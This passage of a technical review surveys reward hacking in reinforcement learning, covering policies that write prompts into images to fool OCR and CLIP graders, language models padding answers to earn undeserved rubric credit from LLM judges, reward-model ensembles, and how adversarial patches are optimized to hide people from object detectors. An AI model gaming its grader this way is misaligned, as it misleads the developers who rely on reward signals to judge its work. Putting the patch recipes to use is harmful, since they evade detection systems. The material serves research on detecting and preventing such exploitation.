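An attacker keeps changes small so that people won't notice them. Policy training doesn't have this constraint unless the grader or a KL term penalizes visible changes. Without that penalty, a giant sign is as good a source of reward as a subtle pattern of pixels, and much easier to find.

A policy can find large, plain text more easily than a precise pattern of pixels that makes the text reader mistake one word for another. Generators already draw large text sometimes, and the policy can move towards it in small steps because each slightly larger or plainer sign scores a little higher. The pixel pattern would almost never appear by chance, so the policy would have almost no opportunity to learn it, even if the text reader accepted it every time.

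A policy also benefits from a habit that works on many prompts, such as drawing large upright letters, which helps with a bakery sign, a book cover and a motorway billboard. White-box attacks, by contrast, often compute a separate change for each picture. In the multiplication runs of Li, Pandey and Chen, only widely shared wrong answers spread, which suggests that a flaw specific to one picture is less dangerous in training than its attack success rate implies.

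This argument is weaker for training methods that calculate how each change to an image would alter the score, as Ba and colleagues' method did. The vertical stripes and pixelated textures in their pictures look more like the results of an attack. With the OCR rewards described here, the policy received only a score, so it could not calculate the effect of each change.

The success rate of an attack is therefore a poor estimate of what a policy will exploit. A high rate shows that a flaw exists, but not that the policy will reach it. A low rate for small perturbations doesn't rule out flaws exposed by large, visible changes, because the attack didn't include them. For an OCR reward, a more relevant test would draw the same correct words at several sizes, angles and styles, remove parts of the background, and record how the score changes. This test would immediately reveal the problem with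 the slanted text that scored 0.50. A developer could also compare the starting policy's highest-scoring pictures with its average ones, since training will move the policy towards whatever sets the highest-scoring pictures apart.

### Writing the prompt into the picture

Research on attacks better predicts what happens in training when the attack is large, visible and easy for the policy to produce. Written words are such an attack on CLIP. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2021 that CLIP could label an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on it. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a picture that contains a caption's words is often a good match for that caption.

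A policy can use the same weakness to raise an image-text similarity score. At least one model that generates vector graphics learned to write its prompt into the picture instead of drawing what the prompt described. Vector graphics are pictures stored as code, which makes this shortcut unusually easy. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists text among the basic elements such models can use, alongside circles and polygons. A single line of code can place correctly spelled words in the picture, while drawing a bicycle takes many shapes in the right arrangement.

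A language model that writes vector graphics exploits this flaw in CLIP much more readily than an ordinary image generator does. The language model can copy the prompt exactly into its code, whereas the image generator has to paint each letter and often fails.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe both CLIP similarity and a vision-language judge as possible rewards for text prompts. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model that had never been trained on images, using 16,000 captions and no example drawings. For their sample pictures, the judge supplied the whole reward. Training on icon captions raised a larger judge's accuracy rating for icons from 3.77 to 4.13 but hardly changed CLIP similarity, which went from 30.09 to 30.28. The researchers argue that CLIP suits natural photographs better than simple drawings. But the training judge and the larger judge belong to the same model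 family, so they may miss the same errors.

The flaw also matters for composite graders that add CLIP similarity to an OCR score. Large words that repeat the prompt could raise both scores, even though the two modules appear to check different things, the scene and its lettering. Mao and colleagues compared the picture with a reference picture, which reduces this risk because the reference shows the text at an ordinary size within a complete scene.

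## Rubrics and panels of judges

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging the response to one prompt. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight. A rubric is therefore a composite grader that adds up many small modules. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a question about the age at which children tend to get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric has 16 criteria, including the ages of peak risk, the anatomical explanation and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

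One language model usually judges all the criteria in a rubric. It may judge some kinds of criteria well and others badly, so their false-positive rates can differ.

### A weak and a strong verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The training verifier, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, applied the rubric and supplied the reward. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

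Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and every panel member rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. A criterion does not count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure probably underestimates exploitation.

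| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with panel | Undeserved credits | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

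The agreement and undeserved-credit columns describe the verifiers' verdicts on the untrained model's responses. Undeserved credits are a share of all verdicts, so they are lower than the false-positive rate defined earlier, which is a share of wrong outputs only.

Much of the initial 39% probably comes from ordinary mistakes by GPT-4o-mini, since the policy had barely started training. The rise of about 25 points is better evidence of exploitation. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about the same amount, although the panel gave their responses higher scores overall. With GPT-OSS-120B, some new credits were undeserved throughout training, but their share did not grow.

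HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations, showed the same difference. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

Policies exploited the less accurate verifier more in both subjects, as the simple claim predicts. But the comparison has only two verifiers and one run for each combination. Lyu and colleagues found the reverse for two closely related judges.

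### Which criteria the policy exploited

If training pressure gathers on the weakest part of a rubric, exploitation should become concentrated in particular kinds of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the verifier's mistake in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, usually one of two required elements.
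- In 34.6%, it credited something that the response had only implied or had left without the required explanation.
- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of criterion types was nearly the same for both verifiers and barely changed during training. This is evidence that the policy did not find one especially weak kind of criterion and concentrate on it. However, the groups are broad, and the researchers told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter, so this method would miss concentration on a particular topic. The shares also aren't adjusted for how common each kind of criterion is, so compound criteria could account for a third of the exploitation simply because rubrics contain many of them.

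Yang and colleagues grouped criteria by what each one required and found a clearer pattern. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge on questions from other collections. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, the held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak to about 46%.

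The researchers suspected that fixed criteria made exploitation easier. In further runs, they removed a random half of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping the same criteria for all responses in a GRPO group. Peak scores hardly changed, but the later decline was smaller. Over steps 400 to 600, the average held-out score was 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% under the full rubrics, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%.

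The table shows how often the held-out judge considered different kinds of criteria met at step 600.

| What the criterion concerns | Full rubric | Random half at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Science: impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Medicine: awareness of context | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |

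The training judge credited about the same share of criteria in both runs, so it missed most of this difference. The policy trained on full rubrics fell furthest behind on criteria that required analysis or attention to the particular patient. These figures come from a single checkpoint, so they do not show which criteria the policy stopped meeting first.

Yang and colleagues argue that the policy learned templates. Requirements such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so the same headings and lists earn reward on many prompts, whereas a good comparison of two theories helps with only one question. Late in the science run that used full rubrics, every response reached the length limit.

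The researchers also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which responses to the same prompt differ. It finished slightly worse than ordinary training (27.0% against 28.2% in medicine), and the training judge gave more undeserved credits. This fits the idea that training exerts the most pressure on the parts of a grader that most influence the reward, though the difference is small and comes from one run of each method.

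A policy can still gain from a shortcut after the grader drops one criterion that rewards it, if near-duplicates of that criterion remain. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, three criteria concern the upper age limit, and one of them requires a separate section with that title. If the grader drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, compared with half the time if it treats them as a block. Dropping blocks improved the held-out score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. The largest gain is doubtful, because an earlier pair of runs with the same settings favoured independent dropping by 1.1 points.

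### Planted biases that earned equal rewards

Natural flaws differ both in how often the judge rewards them and in how easily the policy produces them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) kept the reward constant by planting one known bias in each training run. A response earned its ordinary rubric score, plus 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature, which was a set of particular words, a kind closing wish, praise for the response itself or a fixed structure.

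The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on prompts from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Kind closing | Step 68 | 1.02 |
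| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | Not exploited | |
| VerInstruct | Kind closing | Not exploited | |

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses. Such features took longer to spread, probably because training on the rubric discouraged them while the bonus encouraged them. The three-word phrases that Egashira and colleagues tested behaved similarly.

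Every feature earned the same bonus, so the size of the judge's error cannot explain why exploitation began at step 68 for one feature and as late as step 478 for another. The researchers suggest that the two features that were never exploited were too rare in their collections for the policy to discover. That would fit the evidence on exposure, but the odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is.

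Changing the bonus had a smaller effect. For particular words on HealthBench, onset moved from step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 to step 70 with a bonus of 1. For the fixed structure on VerInstruct, onset moved only from step 316 to step 262. Once the policy had begun using that structure, it took about as long to spread with any bonus. The starting model produced the structure correctly only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the model's limited skill may have slowed the spread.

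The biases the model exploited last did the most harm. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score after training was 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with a bonus for a kind closing, and only 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. Self-praise was also the most damaging bias on VerInstruct, and a developer who stopped monitoring after the first few hundred steps would not have seen the model exploit it.

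### A correctly applied rubric that rewards worse answers

A policy can also score well on a rubric while giving worse answers, even when the verifier makes few mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B with its starting model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

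On a seven-point scale, the panel's average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 during training. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria that require facts and one that forbids false statements, all with equal weight. A longer answer that covers two more facts but adds a false statement still earns 0.1 more reward. If the shorter answer already contained a false statement, adding another doesn't lower the reward.

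| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
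| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |

Safety disclaimers improved most, although they carried only about a sixth of the weight of specific statements. A policy can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any medical answer, whereas a specific statement requires knowledge of the question. How easily the policy could produce and reuse a statement therefore seems to have mattered more than the statement's weight. The medical checklists described in the first section had a similar gap, since no criterion forbade an unwarranted high-risk test.

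A stronger verifier reduced this problem but did not remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Some of the apparent decline may have occurred because the panel, when judging without a rubric, was instructed to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. The link between the balance of the rubric and the decline in quality is only a correlation. Training on rubrics with more penalties would test whether it is causal.

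### Four evaluators and the same collapse

Adding criteria to a rubric adds specialist modules. Developers can also add redundant judges, hoping that an output that fools one will not fool the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. An evaluator received each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", but not the correct answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

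At first, the four-billion-parameter policy served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with much longer training while the reward kept rising. By then, its solutions were full of empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the reward over four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed late in training, as before. The policy had again found formulas that most evaluators accepted.

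Averaging logarithms is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, as Soft-TIFA does for images. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the geometric mean is only 0.29, compared with an ordinary average of 0.68. A solution that received a very low probability from one evaluator would have lost much of its reward, so the successful formulas more likely exploited weaknesses in all four to some extent. The average alone doesn't show how much each evaluator contributed. There was already reason to suspect SmolLM3, because accuracy had also declined after a peak when it was the only evaluator.

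Showing the evaluator the correct answer for a small share of the problems worked much better than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with 1%. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If an empty formula raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 when the evaluator lacks the answer, the reward rises by about 0.04. When the evaluator has the answer, a wrong solution might score 0.01 and a correct one 0.99, a difference of about 4.6 in reward. If that happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is about 0.05, enough to cancel the gain. This training method did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so the larger penalty kept its full size.

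### Averaging and taking the minimum

Earlier work on learned reward models had shown that results depend heavily on the aggregation rule. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement proportional to the variance of the scores.

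The table applies these rules to four invented responses, with the constant set to 0.5. Learned reward models often have no maximum score, so one model's error can be very large.

| Response | Scores from five models | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 from all five | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Good, but one model wrongly scores it low | 0.8 from four, 0.1 from one | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
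| Bad, but fools one model | 0.2 from four, 4.0 from one | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Bad, but fools all five | 0.9 from all five | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the table, averaging the models' scores ranks a bad response that one model overrates above both good ones. The simple claim about the weakest module fits this case well, because a policy can gain by exploiting a single unreliable model. Taking the minimum score removes that incentive as long as another model scores the response correctly. But it also lets one overly strict model give a good response a low final score. In the table, this puts one of the good responses below the overrated bad one.

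No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus a shared error and an error of its own. Averaging more models shrinks the effect of the separate errors, and taking the minimum selects the lowest of them, but neither changes the shared error. The disagreement penalty for the shared error is zero because all the models have it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for averages. When the models share a bias, the policy trained on the ensemble converges to the one that is best for the biased average reward.

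Coste and colleagues tested the rules using a large reward model in place of human judgement. This model labelled the training data for smaller reward models, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined reward. As the number of samples grew, the true score eventually fell when they averaged the rewards, but not when they used either of the conservative rules.

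In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. When the researchers trained on the models' average score with reversed labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold, as would be expected if the policy was exploiting some of them. With the disagreement penalty, disagreement grew by only about 20%.

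Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. Taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the alternatives, while taking the average usually performed at or near the top. The conservative rules did slightly better on one summarisation task with smaller reward models, where the researchers suspected that disagreement between models was a greater problem. This may also explain the results of Coste and colleagues, whose reversed labels increased disagreement between their models.

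Taking the minimum score causes another problem when the models are trained on comparisons. This training determines only the difference between two responses' scores, so each model can add its own constant to its scores for a given prompt. If one model's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', it will always supply the minimum. Averaging the scores under GRPO avoids this problem because a constant added to every score in a group cancels out. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with it by training their models to keep scores centred near zero.

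They also tested how different the reward models needed to be. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then turned each into five reward models with different seeds. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when used to choose the best of many responses, reward models built on the same language model tended to overrate the same ones. On the summarisation task, the outside judge was a larger reward model trained on people's preferences. It preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases when one reward model made the selection, 87.3% with five built on the same language model and 90% with five built on different ones.

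Even in the more varied ensembles, the members had flaws in common. For a general assistant, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the training preferences. Policies trained on preferences doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had begun to produce outputs that were far from the training examples and that all the members scored wrongly in the same way.

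### Panels as held-out judges

Shared errors also limit how well a panel can detect exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they judged the trained policies with PaLM 2, a language model that had not learned from the same preference data, than with the larger reward model, which had.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three developers to reduce this risk. They compared the members' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts using F1, a measure of accuracy, averaged over passes and failures so that both counted equally.

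| Judge | Match with medical experts | Match with science experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agreed with the experts about as well as its individual members did, so combining three models gave little or no gain. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria in the training rubrics. These figures come from different data than the expert scores, so the two cannot be compared directly, but together they suggest the members often make the same mistakes.

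GPT-OSS-120B also agreed with the experts as closely as the panel did, so the panel may not have been the more reliable judge when it rejected a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B had credited. The exploitation rates of 15% to 28% for that verifier are therefore less certain than the rise under GPT-4o-mini. The expert comparison used responses from older GPT-4 models, so it does not show how well any of these judges would grade responses from a policy trained to satisfy a rubric.

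Changes over time are easier to interpret than a single gap between two judges. A constant ten-point upward bias raises a judge's whole curve, but it cannot make that judge's scores rise while another's fall. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on this divergence, though they acknowledge that the held-out judge's errors could also change as the policy does.

Running strong judges throughout training is expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training verifier's score peaked at or near the end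 of every run, even in runs where the panel's score had already begun to fall.

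## Adversarial patches against object detectors

Combining several judges protects a grader only if an output that fools one judge does not also fool the others. Security researchers have tested a similar condition on object detectors with adversarial patches, which are image regions optimized to cause errors in a vision model and then printed or pasted into a scene. Some optimize one patch against several detectors at once and measure its success on each, which shows which detectors the optimization affected most.

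### How a patch is optimized

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that hides the person holding it from the detector YOLOv2. This detector examines an image in a single pass and gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. The researchers began with random pixels and minimised

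loss = detection score + α × unprintability + β × roughness

The detection score is the highest objectness score in the image. Unprintability is the sum of each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour, and roughness is the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. The researchers chose the constants α and β by trial.

At each step, a program rotates the current patch by up to 20 degrees, randomly changes its size, brightness, contrast and noise, and pastes it onto photographs of people. It then calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would alter the loss and adjusts the pixels, but doesn't change the detector. Averaging over many photographs and random changes, called expectation over transformation, favours a patch that works under varied conditions.

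On test photographs, the patch that minimised the objectness score cut the share of people detected from 100% to 26.46%, while a patch of random noise cut it only to 87.14%. The starting figure is 100% because the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs served as the standard. When the patch minimised the score for the class "person" instead, the detector still found 77.58% of people. When it minimised the product of the two scores, the detector found 39.31%, and one patch made this way resembled a teddy bear.

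The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Thys and colleagues suggested optimizing against several kinds of detector at once. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds on their basic procedure and attacks the same detector they did.

### One pattern for two detectors

*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) gives direct evidence about where optimization is most effective. The researchers designed shirt patterns to fool YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN and tested them digitally on video. An attack counted as successful on a frame if the detector missed the person wearing the shirt but still detected a person in ordinary clothes.

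| Detector | Pattern for this detector alone | Average of both losses | Worst-case weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 60% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61% | 32% | 47% |

YOLOv2 was already easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, and averaging widened the gap. The shared pattern kept about four fifths of a dedicated pattern's success rate against YOLOv2, but only about half against Faster R-CNN.

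Optimizing the detectors' average score can produce this result whenever the detectors respond differently to the same change. Suppose that darkening part of the pattern lowers YOLOv2's score by 0.03 and raises Faster R-CNN's by 0.01. The average falls by 0.01, so optimization darkens the pattern even though this makes Faster R-CNN harder to fool. The translation runs had the same problem when one reward varied much more than the other.

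Worst-case weighting, also called min-max optimization, gives more weight to the detector that still finds the wearer most confidently. A penalty with strength γ keeps the weights from moving too far from equality. For two detectors with fixed losses, the best weight for the first is

weight = 1/2 + (first loss − second loss) / (2γ)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If the losses are 0.8 and 0.2 and γ is 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A very large γ gives a plain average, and a γ near zero puts all the weight on the detector with the higher loss. In the T-shirt experiment, this raised success against Faster R-CNN by 15 points and cost 7 points against YOLOv2. A frame that fools both detectors must fool the harder one, so the share of such frames could be at most 32% with averaging but up to 47% with worst-case weighting.

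The imbalance can be much larger. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits, two of them harder to fool than the others. Attacks that weighted the classifiers equally fooled all four in 48.17% of cases, and attacks that used worst-case weighting did so in 90.16%. With worst-case weighting, success against the two harder classifiers rose by an average of 31.47 points, while success against the two easier ones fell by only 0.86 points.

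### When the more vulnerable detector escapes

A patch optimized against several detectors does not always work best on the one that is easiest to fool. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured patches by how far they lowered average precision (AP), which summarises how well a detector finds people across confidence thresholds. A patch designed only for YOLOv3 cut that detector's AP from 87.00% to 32.89%, and a patch designed only for Faster R-CNN cut that detector's AP from 91.04% to 50.97%. YOLOv3 was therefore the more vulnerable of the two, but a patch optimized against both detectors with equal weight barely lowered its AP.

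| Weight on YOLOv3 | Weight on Faster R-CNN | AP of YOLOv3 | AP of Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 82.66% | 50.29% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 82.71% | 47.83% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 82.06% | 54.83% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 66.08% | 68.85% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 40.25% | 76.45% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 45.09% | 47.10% |

With equal weights, the patch looked much like the one designed for Faster R-CNN alone. It resembled the one designed for YOLOv3 only when YOLOv3 had 95% of the weight. No fixed weighting in the table produced a good attack on both detectors, but worst-case weighting did.

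The loss may explain why Faster R-CNN dominated. It adds up the confidence of every candidate person box that scores above a threshold, so a detector that proposes more boxes can influence the patch more than its weight suggests. This explanation is uncertain because Tan and colleagues do not report how strongly each detector's loss responded to changes in the patch. Still, their results fit the claim about the most influential module better than the claim about the weakest one.

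A patch's effect on one detector also depends on which other detectors are in the objective. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimized patches against different combinations of YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD, another single-pass detector. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over all object classes. The first row shows the effect of covering part of the object with plain grey.

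| Detectors attacked | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (grey patch) | 58.89% | 46.95% | 56.89% |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09% | 33.87% | 21.00% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15% | 28.30% | 29.03% |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |
| All three | 22.91% | 29.40% | 30.65% |

When the researchers attacked YOLOv5 and SSD together, most of the gain came against SSD. The resulting patch hurt YOLOv5 less than the patch designed for SSD and the third detector did. But when the researchers targeted all three detectors, SSD's mAP was only 1.43 points lower than when they targeted just the other two. The share of the gain that comes against a detector can therefore depend on which other detectors are attacked with it.

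Balancing detectors has not always made much difference. Zhu and colleagues' published update rule lowers the weight of detectors with high losses, the opposite of worst-case weighting, to avoid focusing too much on them. Removing the adaptive weights raised mAP by only 0.10 to 0.39 points. *RPATTACK* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also adds weights to avoid "over-optimizing" either YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN. In one comparison without the other refinements, the weights raised the share of boxes removed from 94.3% to 95.2% for YOLOv4 and from 89.2% to 89.6% for Faster R-CNN. The attack used only the sign of each detector's gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change. Ignoring the size of the gradients may already have removed much of the imbalance.

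### Transfer to detectors outside the objective

In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage for a whole car and tested it in a driving simulator. They optimized it against four detectors, two of them convolutional networks (YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt), which analyze an image by combining local patterns, and two of them transformers (Swin-T and ViTDet), which can relate more distant parts of the image.

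The researchers chose these four by comparing the detectors' gradients, which show how to change the camouflage to fool each detector. Adding a detector contributes little if its gradient is similar to another's, and opposing gradients can cancel. To reduce this conflict, the method divides the car's surface into small squares, then rescales the detectors' gradients within each square to a common size and adjusts their directions. The rescaling, like the separate normalization in the translation runs, prevents one detector from dominating merely because its gradient is larger. The method then gives more weight to detectors that remain hard to fool.

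An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. For the physical test, the researchers put the printed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model.

| Test | Four detectors attacked | Other convolutional networks | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% |
| Scale model | 65.71% | 72.76% | 70.63% |

The camouflage worked slightly better on the unseen detectors than on the four used to design it. This may be because those four were chosen to be dissimilar, which made them unusually hard to fool as a set. The variety of detectors mattered more than their number. Camouflage designed against Faster R-CNN and the closely related Cascade R-CNN transferred much less well than camouflage designed against two dissimilar detectors, and adding a fifth detector to the four brought little improvement.

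Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches designed for D-DETR, a transformer, succeeded against YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, but patches designed for YOLO detectors succeeded against D-DETR only 16.19% to 61.90% of the time. The YOLO patches succeeded against Faster R-CNN 3.81% to 29.90% of the time.

A patch can even harm an unseen detector more than its target. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes a patch for a potted plant, designed for Faster R-CNN, that lowered that detector's confidence by 41.6% and YOLOv11's by 100%. Similarly, an output that a policy learns from one module could reduce another module's accuracy more than the first's.

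Two detectors from the same family may protect a grader little better than one. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a patch designed only for YOLOv2 cut the AP of the unseen YOLOv4 from 94.60% to 49.49%, whereas one designed for Faster R-CNN cut it only to 86.61%. Designing a patch against more varied detectors does not always improve its transfer. A patch designed for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 cut YOLOv4's AP to 44.05%, but when Faster R-CNN was added to the objective, the patch cut it only to 70.85%.

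### Printed patches and defences

Patches usually lose some of their effect when printed. In the T-shirt experiments, a printed shirt fooled YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%, compared with 74% and 61% for the digital versions. The best of Tan and colleagues' shirts succeeded 56.87% of the time against YOLOv2 at two to four metres, but only 15.62% of the time against a version of Faster R-CNN that they had not attacked. At eight to ten metres, none of their shirts worked. *AdvScene* (2026) lists what a printed patch must survive, including changes in viewpoint, distance and lighting, and argues that better methods of making patches do not solve the problem of evaluating them.

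One defence is adversarial training, which adds images containing patches to a detector's training data. After Tan and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on images with one of their patches, its AP on test images with that patch rose from 26.17% to 87.84%. On images with a very different patch from earlier work, its AP fell from 86.22% to 82.91%. They tested the retrained detector only on existing patches, not on new ones optimized against it. A policy that continues to train against a repaired module can look for new flaws, as policies did when Lyu and colleagues blocked individual strings.

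*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) therefore treats attack and defence as repeated rounds, in which each side responds to the other.

Other defences make the attacker satisfy more conditions. *AdROD* (2026) generates a varied set of detectors and combines their results. It tested attacks optimized against two or ten generated detectors, and found that fooling them with one patch became harder as the number of detectors grew. The resulting patches still worked on the original detector but were much less effective against the full system.

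*SpaNN* (2025) adds a separate check that looks for patches. To test it, the researchers optimized a patch for both hiding people and avoiding the check:

loss = (1 − γ) × loss for hiding people + γ × loss for avoiding the check

Here γ sets the balance between the two aims. Patches that avoided the check were less effective at hiding people. The style check in Gaia2 worked similarly. Such a check helps most when avoiding it forces the attacker to give up part of the attack.

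### Which results apply to policy training

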